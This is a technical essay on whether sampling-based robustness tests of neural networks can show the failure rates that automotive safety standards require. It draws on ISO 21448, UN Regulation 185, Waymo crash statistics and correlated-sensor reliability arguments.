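The draft's clause on "statistical reliability engineering" covers the splitting methods of Webb and colleagues and of Tit and colleagues. The assessor sets a critical probability before the test, taking into account the task, the use and accepted good practice. The network counts as robust if its violation probability is below this critical probability.

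The clause gives no value for the critical probability, no confidence level and no number of samples, and neither does the rest of the draft. The draft mentions confidence intervals only in an example about retraining a network on resampled data.

This is a serious gap because the tester knows only an estimate of $p$. Suppose the critical probability is 0.001 and the tester draws 100 noisy copies without a failure. The estimate is zero, which is below the critical probability. But a network with a $p$ of 0.01, ten times the critical probability, has a 37% chance of producing no failures in 100 draws. More samples don't entirely solve the problem. Even with a million draws, a network whose $p$ is exactly 0.001 produces an estimate below 0.001 about half the time. Comparing a 95% upper confidence bound with the critical probability instead would reduce that chance to at most 5%.

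Tit and colleagues' test has a stated error $\alpha$, so a developer who used it could follow the draft and report a confidence level. The draft does not require one, however, and a network reported without one would also count as "robust".

The clause also covers two measures that don't estimate $p$. Shannon entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the possible labels. ISO/IEC treats low entropy as a sign of robustness, but a network that calls a pedestrian a cyclist with 99% confidence also has low entropy. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off and measures how much the output varies. Either measure must be converted into a failure rate before a critical probability can be applied to it.

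The ISO/IEC draft describes the statistical approaches as "not sound", unlike some formal methods, because they can label a network robust when it isn't. It adds that they can provide counterexamples, which is right, and that they can explore the entire input space, which needs a qualification. A few thousand draws visit very little of the region, and splitting can miss the main group of failures. The draft recommends using two other kinds of measure, based on how well the classes separate and on the curvature of the network's outputs, only to compare networks. It has no such caution for reliability engineering.

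### Sequences of outputs

ISO/IEC is more cautious about networks in a control loop, where the tester has to examine whole sequences of outputs to check whether the system can reach a dangerous state. The draft warns that sampling can miss some of the sequences that lead to one, especially if the environment is random and responds non-linearly, and that the probability of the missed sequences is hard to assess. It therefore recommends statistical methods only when the output space has few dimensions and the tester can run enough sequences to cover it properly.

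The number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. The car in the Racetrack game has nine possible accelerations at each step, so there are about 3.5 billion sequences of ten steps. But a tester doesn't have to cover them all to bound the probability of a crash. If 3,000 independent simulated runs produce no crash, the tester can use the no-failure rule to conclude with 95% confidence that the crash probability is below 0.1%, however many sequences are possible.

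The recommendation is therefore stricter than statistically necessary if the simulator assigns the right probability to every event. The warning is more convincing for crashes too rare to appear in a few thousand runs, and for simulators in which other drivers don't react as they would on the road.

### Part 2 and proofs

According to ISO/IEC (2023), the published standard on formal methods, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it takes some form of formal analysis. The methods in Part 2 include solvers, abstract interpretation (which calculates guaranteed ranges) and reachability analysis. A formal tool can return a mathematical proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, according to the ISO/IEC summary.

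Part 3 has no "inconclusive" verdict. A network is robust if its violation probability is below the threshold, and a tester with too few samples to decide has no verdict to report. A sequential test would avoid this problem because the tester could keep sampling.

Part 2 also requires a more precise question, because a verifier needs an exact rule and an exact region before it can start. Part 3 lets the developer define disturbances, and how the network should respond to them, through the choice of test data. This makes testing easier when a disturbance such as fog can't be written as a formula, but it leaves the distribution behind the resulting failure rate unstated.

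### What the car standards quantify

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault.

ISO 26262 gives target failure rates for random hardware faults, such as a memory cell that stops working, but none for software. Software faults are systematic, meaning the same conditions trigger them every time, so the developer has to prevent them or find and remove them. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains why this approach fails for perception. The paper presents BMW's safety argument for its first system that lets the driver look away from the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Its example is a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres with a position error of at most one metre. Intensive testing will always turn up cases that violate this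 requirement, and developers can reduce their number but can't eliminate them.

ISO 26262 also assumes that the specification itself is safe. Werling and colleagues note that if the specification doesn't mention potholes, the analysis won't produce any safety requirement for them.

ISO 21448 instead covers hazards that arise when a system misreads a scene. It lists a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input among the causes of such hazards, and notes that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning (ISO, 2022). It excludes cybersecurity, which falls under ISO/SAE 21434. A violation probability under random noise could therefore support a safety argument under ISO 21448, while evidence of resistance to deliberate attacks belongs mainly under ISO/SAE 21434.

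The central requirement of ISO 21448 is an acceptance criterion, which represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. The criterion may be a number taken from traffic statistics, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour or one accident per given number of kilometres. It can also be qualitative. For a lane-keeping assistant, ISO suggests comparing an unwanted steering intervention with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to handle.

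The second requirement is a validation target, a value that the manufacturer uses to argue that the acceptance criterion is met. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) describes it as an amount of testing, in hours or representative miles. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers evaluate the hazards, specify the criteria and then plan tests to show that the system meets them. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) adds that developers divide the overall criterion into targets for classes of scenario, with statistical confidence bounds for each. The manufacturer has to justify its choice of confidence level.

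An example from Werling and colleagues shows how this can work for driver assistance. Suppose the acceptable rate is one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours, because the driver can correct it. If failures occur at a constant rate, the no-failure rule applies with hours in place of draws, and 95% confidence takes

$$T = 1{,}000 \times \ln 20 \approx 2{,}996 \text{ hours.}$$

The manufacturer can meet this target with field tests. At 99% confidence, the target would be 4,605 hours.

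### From the car to the network

None of this yet gives a critical probability for the pedestrian network. Its $p$ is a rate per noisy image, while the criterion is a rate per hour or kilometre for the whole car. To connect them, the manufacturer needs to know how often the car meets pedestrians, how many wrong frames in a row the tracking software can tolerate, and how often a missed pedestrian leads to a collision.

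ISO 21448 suggests such a breakdown for systems that don't rely on the driver, but Werling and colleagues' main complaint is that it is vague about how to do it. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) points out that the standard uses the term "performance targets" for parts of the system without defining it. That paper, on laser-based object detection, also found no earlier work on whether a target met under one condition is met under another. For example, a network that meets its target on dry roads may miss it in fog.

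ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts the two car standards to machine learning and shifts attention from program code to data and tools. Werling and colleagues argue that it leaves this gap open because it assumes that someone has already turned the criterion for the vehicle into error rates, probabilities or other metrics for the AI component, which they say hasn't happened for self-driving cars. A critical probability for the pedestrian network would be one such metric. A car maker could test the network against it with any of the sampling methods, but the number would have to come from an analysis of the whole car. BMW's framework fills the gap with simulations that combine measured uncertainties of the components and of traffic.

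### The UN regulation

The new United Nations rules on automated driving don't set a number that would settle the matter. They consist of a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a parallel global technical regulation that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. United Nations (2026) notified governments of the first, draft Regulation No. 185, on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

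Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk (UN News, June 2026). They present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument backed by test results. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft global text by the law firm Sidley, found no quantitative performance requirements in it. One qualitative requirement is that the system's driving must not cause a collision. No number of tests can show that the collision rate is exactly zero, so the manufacturer still has to argue that some rate above zero is tolerable.

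The drafters chose this approach deliberately. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said that both texts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail criteria.

The manufacturer does have to provide its own numbers. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph requiring the safety case to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" used to show reasonable coverage of the operational design domain. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in stressing this requirement, but the quoted text is clear. The requirement favours testing many scenes over testing many noisy copies of a few. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a guidance document on providing evidence for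 the requirements, submitted for a UN session in November 2026.

### Noise limits for a driving model

*When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, June 2026) attempts to fit sampled robustness results into ISO 21448. The researchers tested Alpamayo R1, a model with 10 billion parameters that turns camera images into a planned path of 64 points and a written explanation. Both work at NVIDIA, which developed the model. They ran it on 1,996 recorded driving clips, each in its original form and under each of eight disturbances: Gaussian noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10, 30, 50 or 70, darkening, brightening, and two densities of fog.

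For each type of manoeuvre, they looked for the highest noise level at which the average distance between the planned and recorded paths grew by less than 15%. They estimated the uncertainty in this threshold by bootstrap resampling, which means drawing clips at random from the existing set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the old one, and then recalculating the threshold. The spread of the results over 10,000 repetitions gives a 95% interval.

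They also measured how badly the model failed. In 34% of the disturbed runs the written explanation changed, and in those runs the path moved about five times as far from the undisturbed one. They used a statistical model to sort these runs into six bands by size of deviation, and called the top two "high-severity". The last column of the table gives the share of high-severity cases multiplied by how often the explanation changed.

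| Manoeuvre | Clips | Highest safe $\sigma$ | 95% interval | High-severity share, runs with changed explanation | The same cases, share of all disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in lane | 213 | 50 | 10 to 70 | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 30 to 70 | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 30 to 70 | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 6.8% | 1.9% |
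| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 8.8% | 3.1% |
| Moving right around an obstacle | 7 | 30 | 30 to 70 | 13.6% | 5.4% |

The threshold for all clips together was 50. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a single limit is too strict for four of the six manoeuvres with at least 30 clips, and that a useful specification needs both a noise threshold and a severity rate for each manoeuvre. The second conclusion has better support, because the manoeuvres that tolerated the most noise often had the worst failures.

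The first is weak, because every interval in the table includes 50. For intersections, 42% of the resampled sets gave a threshold below 70. The strongest case for a looser limit is turning right, but it rests on 40 clips in which noise seemed to improve the driving, an effect the researchers attribute to the small sample. The overall limit of 50 only narrowly excludes 70. On the clips with a classified manoeuvre, the average error at $\sigma = 70$ was 2.214 metres, just above the 2.209 allowed by the 15% budget. A cautious assessor would use the lower end of each interval, which is 10 for staying in lane, so the single limit looks too generous there.

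The researchers assign their results to five places in ISO 21448:

| Clause | Subject | What the study supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Specification of the functionality | Noise threshold for each manoeuvre, with its interval |
| 6.4 | Risk evaluation | High-severity share |
| 6.5 | Acceptance criteria for the residual risk | Threshold and severity share together |
| 7.3 | Triggering conditions | Noise level at which the model starts to fail |
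| 12 | Evaluation of the achievement of SOTIF | The combined argument for release |

The entry for clause 6.5 is the hardest to accept. An acceptance criterion has to specify how much risk is tolerable, while the noise threshold is a test result that depends on the 15% budget, which the researchers call reasonable but arbitrary. Changing the budget to 10% or 20% moved each threshold by at most one step, but a step is 20 in $\sigma$. The maximum severity share has no value, because deriving it from a tolerable level of risk to society was outside the study's scope. The mapping also has no entry for clauses 9 to 11, which cover the test strategy and the evaluation of known and unknown scenarios.

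Another assumption is that a large deviation from the planned path is dangerous. The study recorded no collisions or traffic violations, and the researchers describe the high-severity label as a stand-in for them.

The 15% rule also limits the average error, not the probability of a violation. The undisturbed model was off by 2.12 metres on average at intersections, so the rule allows the average to rise by 32 centimetres. If noise sent the car 30 metres further off course in one clip out of 100 and changed nothing else, the average would rise by 30 centimetres and the model would pass. A rule for each clip, such as a maximum deviation of one metre, would let the tester count failures. If all 344 intersection clips passed, the exact no-failure bound would put the failure rate below 0.9% at 95% confidence, provided the clips were independent and typical of the intersections the car will meet.

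Priyadershi and Frtunikj present their analysis as exploratory, not as a compliance procedure, and note that the automotive standards don't yet cover such models. They tested one model on one dataset. If their noise levels are on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, even the lowest level, 10, is about 20 times the noise that the camera study cited earlier found in processed images. The thresholds may therefore describe conditions that a working camera rarely produces. Dirt on the lens, dropped frames and delayed images, which the study didn't test, could matter more on the road.

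## Can sampling demonstrate the failure rates that road vehicles need?

To set a critical probability for the pedestrian network, the manufacturer has to convert the whole car's target failure rate, usually stated per hour or per mile, into a violation probability per image.

Suppose the target is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or $10^{-8}$ per hour. ISO 26262 uses this figure for random hardware faults in the most critical functions, not for neural networks. Even at this rate, a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would have three such failures a year.

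### From an hour to an image

Suppose the network processes 30 images a second, or 108,000 an hour, and assume for now that its errors are independent and that every one is dangerous. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the conversion. If a system receives $K$ inputs an hour and fails on each with probability $p$, the probability $P$ of at least one failure in $t$ hours is

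$$P = 1-(1-p)^{Kt} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{-\ln(1-P)}{Kt} \approx \frac{P}{Kt}.$$

A failure probability of $P = 10^{-8}$ over one hour corresponds to $p = 9.3 \times 10^{-14}$ per image. By the no-failure rule, showing this at 95% confidence requires testing $3.2 \times 10^{13}$ images without an error, which would take just over a century at 10,000 images a second.

Multilevel splitting can estimate probabilities this small around a single photograph in under a minute. But the hourly target is an average over everything the car encounters, so the number of scenes tested limits what a tester can claim about that average, even if the estimate for each scene is precise.

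The assumption that every error is dangerous is far too strict, because most images show nothing in the car's path. If a pedestrian steps in front of the car once an hour and the network's errors matter only then, the target becomes $10^{-8}$ per encounter. Showing this takes 300 million encounters without a dangerous miss. If each encounter lasts five seconds, or 150 images, the computer can process them all in 52 days. Collecting 300 million independent encounters is harder, because a single car would need 34,000 years to record them.

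New encounters also need labels. Butler and Finelli point out that a tester has to determine whether each answer is right, which can take longer than running the program. A noisy copy of a photograph keeps the original's label, so a computer can check the network's answer without further labeling. For a new scene, a person or a more accurate sensor has to establish where the pedestrian was.

### Errors that last

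Tracking software can fill short gaps, so suppose the car reacts too late only if the network misses the pedestrian in five images in a row. Suppose also that the probability $p$ of a miss is $10^{-3}$ per image. If the errors are independent, the probability of five misses in a row is $10^{-15}$. Even a car that always had a pedestrian in view would have such a run only about once in nine billion hours.

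Now suppose that one error in a hundred comes from a condition that lasts, such as low sun or a dirty lens. The next four images will almost certainly be wrong too, so the probability of five errors in a row is about $0.01 \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-5}$, ten billion times higher than if the errors were independent. If each such condition lasts ten seconds, the same car would encounter one about every 280 hours.

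The violation probability per image is $10^{-3}$ in both cases, so a test on independently drawn images can't tell them apart. If $s$ is the share of errors that last, the probability of five in a row is roughly

$$p^5 + s\,p.$$

The second term is as small as the first only if fewer than one error in a trillion lasts. A tester can estimate $s$ from recorded drives, but not nearly that precisely. If none of 1,000 recorded errors lasted, the rule of three would put $s$ below 0.3% and the probability of five errors in a row below about $3 \times 10^{-6}$.

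Independent noise in each copy mainly causes brief errors. Lasting errors tend to come from the scene and the camera, which stay the same while the noise changes. A tester can look for them by sampling around consecutive images of a recorded drive. If $p$ is close to 1 around each of ten images in a row, tracking will not help.

### What testing alone can show

Engineers faced this difficulty with flight software before they faced it with neural networks. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered software that is allowed a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ during a ten-hour flight. Such software runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

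Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining faults appear ever more rarely. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extending this trend, they calculated that reaching the flight target would require removing 23 faults, and that the last would take an average of 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same pattern in a command and control system. Reaching an average of 289 time units between failures took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching an average of 1,054 took 70 times that long. Testing and repair may work less well for a neural network, since retraining it to correct one error can change its answers to other inputs.

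Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a test without any failures is worth. If failures occur at a constant rate and the tester has no prior information about that rate, the probability that a system runs for another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without a failure is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is one half, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand. Prior knowledge raises these chances. In the simplest version, the tester adds $b$ to the test time $t_0$, as if the system had already run for $b$ hours without a failure. For an even chance of another million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test, the tester must start with $b$ = 999,000, so nearly all the confidence comes from what the tester believed beforehand.

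Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the no-failure rule to cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher.

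The illustrative target of $10^{-8}$ per hour is even stricter. At 25 miles an hour, the human death rate corresponds to $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, 27 times the target.

A sequential test lets the manufacturer continue after a failure, but it can't make the shortest successful test much shorter. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, at 99% confidence the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer miles than the no-failure rule only if the manufacturer accepts a more than 92% chance of rejecting a good system.

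### 271 million driverless miles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
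| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With three events, the exact 95% upper bound is 0.029 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate. This is strong evidence that the vehicles have fewer serious crashes overall than human drivers.

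Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Even if none of the crashes had been fatal, 271.3 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the 1.09 in Kalra and Paddock's example. The comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, and the cities it covers get no significant snowfall.

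An earlier study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, broadly supports these results. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reported 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. The difference in all crashes ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small, so a rate from one city may not apply to another.

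Waymo combines the miles of all its software releases, because splitting them would weaken the statistics. A bound for the current release needs that release's own miles. If that release had driven a tenth of the total without a serious crash, the bound would be 0.11 per million miles, still about half the human rate. Waymo says it uses a safety case, rather than these figures, to decide beforehand whether a release is safe enough.

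The record measures the complete car, including its other sensors and remote assistance, and contains no information about the violation probability of any one network. It is also too short to demonstrate the illustrative target. At 25 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles take 10.9 million hours, and showing a rate below $10^{-8}$ per hour would take 28 times as many hours, even with no failures.

### Starting from a belief

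One response is to count earlier evidence explicitly. In 2019 and 2020, Zhao, Strigini and colleagues did this for road tests of autonomous vehicles, using conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, which an engineer can rarely justify. The conservative version needs one or two statements about the failure rate, and uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

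Suppose the engineers are confident, with probability $\theta$, that the true rate $\lambda$ is no higher than a design goal $\lambda_0$. They want to show that it is no higher than a required value $\lambda^*$, which is larger. In the least favourable case, a good car sits exactly at $\lambda_0$, where it is most likely to fail the test, and a bad one sits just above $\lambda^*$, where it is most likely to pass. After $n$ miles without a failure, this gives

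$$P(\lambda \le \lambda^* \mid \text{no failure}) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta\, e^{-\lambda_0 n}}{\theta\, e^{-\lambda_0 n} + (1-\theta)\, e^{-\lambda^* n}}.$$

For a required rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a goal ten times lower, the number of miles needed for 95% probability depends mostly on $\theta$:

| Belief that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
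| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Engineers who start out 50% confident that a car meets the safety target need more test miles than Kalra and Paddock calculated, and those who start at 95% need none. If a death occurs during testing, the engineers must also state the lowest fatality rate they find believable. Without that limit, the least favourable prior places all the probability of meeting the target on a rate of zero. A single death rules out that rate, so the calculation gives no confidence that the car meets the target.

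The value of $\theta$ still needs to be justified. Littlewood and Strigini considered a manufacturer whose development method has succeeded all $n$ times it was used. Starting with no information about the method, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or 92% after ten successes. This assumes the new product is similar to the old ones, and they knew of no good way to measure similarity for software.

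*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* also found no standard way to turn knowledge of earlier systems into a prior, and recommends a flat prior until a standard method exists. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative that puts more weight on failure rates near zero, would reduce the required distance from 275 million miles to 176 million without any more evidence.

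Sampled violation probabilities can show that a network resists noise better than its predecessor, which is some reason to expect fewer crashes and so to raise $\theta$. But turning "fewer than 3 in 10,000 noisy copies of these photographs fail" into a probability that the car kills fewer than one person per billion miles requires a model of how often each situation occurs and what happens after an error.

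### Weighting by the operational profile

The operational profile is the distribution of inputs that a system meets in use. Software engineers introduced the term, and Zhao describes a model from 2021 that applies it to neural networks. Dong and colleagues extended this approach in 2023 to safety arguments for machine learning components. The method divides the input space into small cells, estimates the probability $O_i$ that an input in use falls in cell $i$, and estimates the violation probability $p_i$ inside that cell, for example by multilevel splitting. The overall probability of an error on a random input is then

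$$\bar p = \sum_i O_i\, p_i.$$

This makes local robustness estimates useful, because it weights each one by how often it matters. Suppose there are only three conditions:

| Condition | Share of driving | Violation probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 0.00001 | 0.000009 |
| Dry night | 9% | 0.0001 | 0.000009 |
| Rain at night | 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The total is 0.000118, and rain at night contributes 85% of it. If the manufacturer sells the car in a city where 5% of driving is in rain at night, and correspondingly less is on clear days, the total rises to about 0.0005, although the network is the same. Drawing more noisy copies wouldn't reveal this. The shares have to come from data on where and when people drive.

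With real images, a more serious problem is that future inputs may fall in cells that the data have never reached. A rule of thumb by Good and Turing estimates the probability that the next input does so as the number of cells containing exactly one observation, divided by the number of observations. If 50 of 1,000 scenes are alone in their cells, about 5% of future scenes will fall in unseen cells, and the total error probability could be as high as 5% unless something limits the errors there.

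If the cells are as small as the usual noise region around a photograph, nearly every photograph is alone in its cell, and the estimated probability that a new photograph falls in an unseen cell is close to 100%. Larger cells, such as "rain at night", are easier to fill, but adding noise to a few photographs doesn't cover them, so the tester needs many independent scenes from each.

### Splitting the target

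A manufacturer can also reduce the amount of testing by accounting for errors that cause no harm. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes a version of this method from ISO 21448, which divides the acceptable rate of harm by three probabilities: that a hazardous error happens in a situation where it could do damage, that nobody can then prevent the accident, and that the accident causes harm of the severity being considered.

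Suppose again that the target is $10^{-8}$ per hour and that a pedestrian steps in front of the car once an hour. If the other sensors fail to make up for a missed pedestrian one time in 100, and an accident follows in one in ten of those cases, the network can miss a pedestrian with probability $10^{-5}$ per encounter and still meet the target. The required test shrinks from 300 million encounters to 300,000, which a fleet of 100 cars could collect in about four months.

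The thousandfold reduction is only as reliable as the two factors behind it. To show with 95% confidence that the other sensors fail in fewer than 1% of such cases, the manufacturer needs 299 cases in which the network missed a pedestrian and the other sensors didn't. At the permitted rate, the network produces only one such case per 100,000 hours of driving, so the manufacturer would have to create them artificially, for example by switching off the network's output during a recorded drive. But this assumes that the other sensors work equally well whether or not the network fails, which is the assumption in doubt.

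Some failures require two events, such as a pedestrian stepping out and the network missing the pedestrian. The manufacturer can bound how often the first event happens and, separately, how often the second follows, then multiply the bounds. If the two bounds have error rates of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, their product has an error rate of at most $\alpha_1+\alpha_2$. Splitting the calculation doesn't shorten a road test, because the car still has to encounter the same number of pedestrians. It helps when the second bound can use encounters from elsewhere, such as a test track or recordings from an older car, but the manufacturer must then show that these encounters are representative.

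The manufacturer could also drive more often where pedestrians are common and correct for this afterwards, as in importance sampling. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* found no study that worked out how much road testing this would save. It reviewed ten approaches and concluded that several have potential, but that each has missing steps or other substantial shortcomings and none can fully replace road testing.

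### Sensors that fail together

Redundancy promises the largest reduction. Werling and colleagues, in their account of BMW's safety framework, illustrate it with a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar. The car brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. With a uniform prior, the estimated miss probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is

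$$p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3 = 1.1\times 10^{-5}.$$

Werling and colleagues note that testing the combined system as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as many.

The factor of 100 comes entirely from assuming independence. Without that assumption, 1,000 encounters with no joint miss give an upper bound of 0.3% on the probability of a joint miss at 95% confidence, which is 270 times the calculated value. If some condition, such as heavy spray from a lorry, blinded two of the sensors in one encounter in 10,000, the true probability would be nine times the estimate, and 90% of tests with 1,000 encounters would include no such case.

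Butler and Finelli made this argument about programs written by separate teams. If three programs each fail on one input in a million and run once a second, the system fails about $10^{-8}$ times per hour, assuming the programs fail independently. Without that assumption, the rate could be anything from zero to about $10^{-2}$. To confirm the $10^{-8}$ figure, engineers would have to measure how often two programs fail together, which takes as long as testing the complete system. Experiments can refute independence but can't establish it at such low rates. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

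Littlewood and Strigini explain that programs fail together, even if their developers never share a mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two networks each miss 10% of pedestrians in the hardest 1% of scenes and none elsewhere, and that their errors are independent within each scene. Each has an average miss probability of 0.001. If their errors were independent across all scenes, both would miss the same pedestrian with probability $10^{-6}$, but the true probability is $0.01 \times 0.1^2 = 10^{-4}$.

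Werling and colleagues therefore estimate each sensor's performance separately for each type of hazardous scenario. Stationary objects, for example, may be harder for several sensors to detect than moving ones. They also model shared causes such as rain, which shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the car's stopping distance. Treating these distances as unrelated could underestimate the risk. This helps with conditions that the engineers have identified, but averaging still hides common causes they don't know about.

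Sampling can easily hide the problem. A tester who adds separately drawn noise to the camera and radar data builds independence into the test, so the result can't be used as evidence of independence.

### An example is still missing

Zhao's 2025 overview gives three steps for connecting a network's violation probability to a claim about a system. The developer has to choose a suitable reliability measure and an acceptable value for it, express it in terms of the network's behaviour, and carry the statistical uncertainty through to the final claim. Zhao lists a complete case study, from local estimates to the system, as an open problem. He describes earlier attempts at this connection, including those based on operational profiles, as initial, and says that developers have to model it case by case.

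BMW's framework, published a few weeks later, uses simulations to follow much of the same approach. However, its examples use inputs such as detection distance and control error, which the developers measure in test drives and on test tracks, rather than violation probabilities around images. Werling and colleagues also warn that they gave up some realism in their examples, particularly in the numbers. The 2026 study of NVIDIA's driving model started from sampled disturbances but didn't connect them to a tolerable collision rate.

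A complete example would need recorded sequences as well as single images. Sampling could provide the probability that the network misses a pedestrian in each image, given the weather and the camera's measured noise. Other data would be needed to determine how long errors last, which of them coincide with errors of the other sensors, and how often people step into the road.

### What sampling does well

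Sampling is much better at disproving a claim than at confirming one. Suppose a supplier states that $p$ is below $10^{-6}$ for a certain scene and input model, and an assessor draws 1,000 noisy copies and finds one failure. If the claim were true, the probability of seeing any failure would be at most 0.1%. Similarly, if two redundant sensors supposedly miss one pedestrian in 1,000 each, independently, a single joint miss in 1,000 encounters is strong evidence against independence.

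Comparing two versions of a network takes relatively few samples too, provided both process the same noisy images. Suppose that among 100,000 images, the old version alone fails on 60 and the new version alone fails on 30. If the versions were equally good, each of these 90 images would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time. Running both versions takes 20 seconds in total at 10,000 images a second. If the 90 images come from only a few scenes, the tester should count scenes instead. The comparison is valid only for the chosen noise.

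Sampling also helps engineers find weak scenes. The computer can test 1,000 noisy copies of each of 1,000 photographs in less than two minutes, and a scene with a $p$ of 0.01 has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing no failures among its 1,000 copies. The engineers can then examine what the worst scenes have in common and collect more like them.

Testers should vary several conditions at once. Werling and colleagues simulated tests of how far away a sensor detects another vehicle, with four factors that might matter. A 100-run plan that changed one factor at a time gave no sign that the other vehicle's orientation mattered. A 96-run plan that covered all 16 combinations showed that it did, and that its effect depended on the test car's speed. Similarly, a network can cope with noise and low light separately but fail to detect a pedestrian when both occur together.
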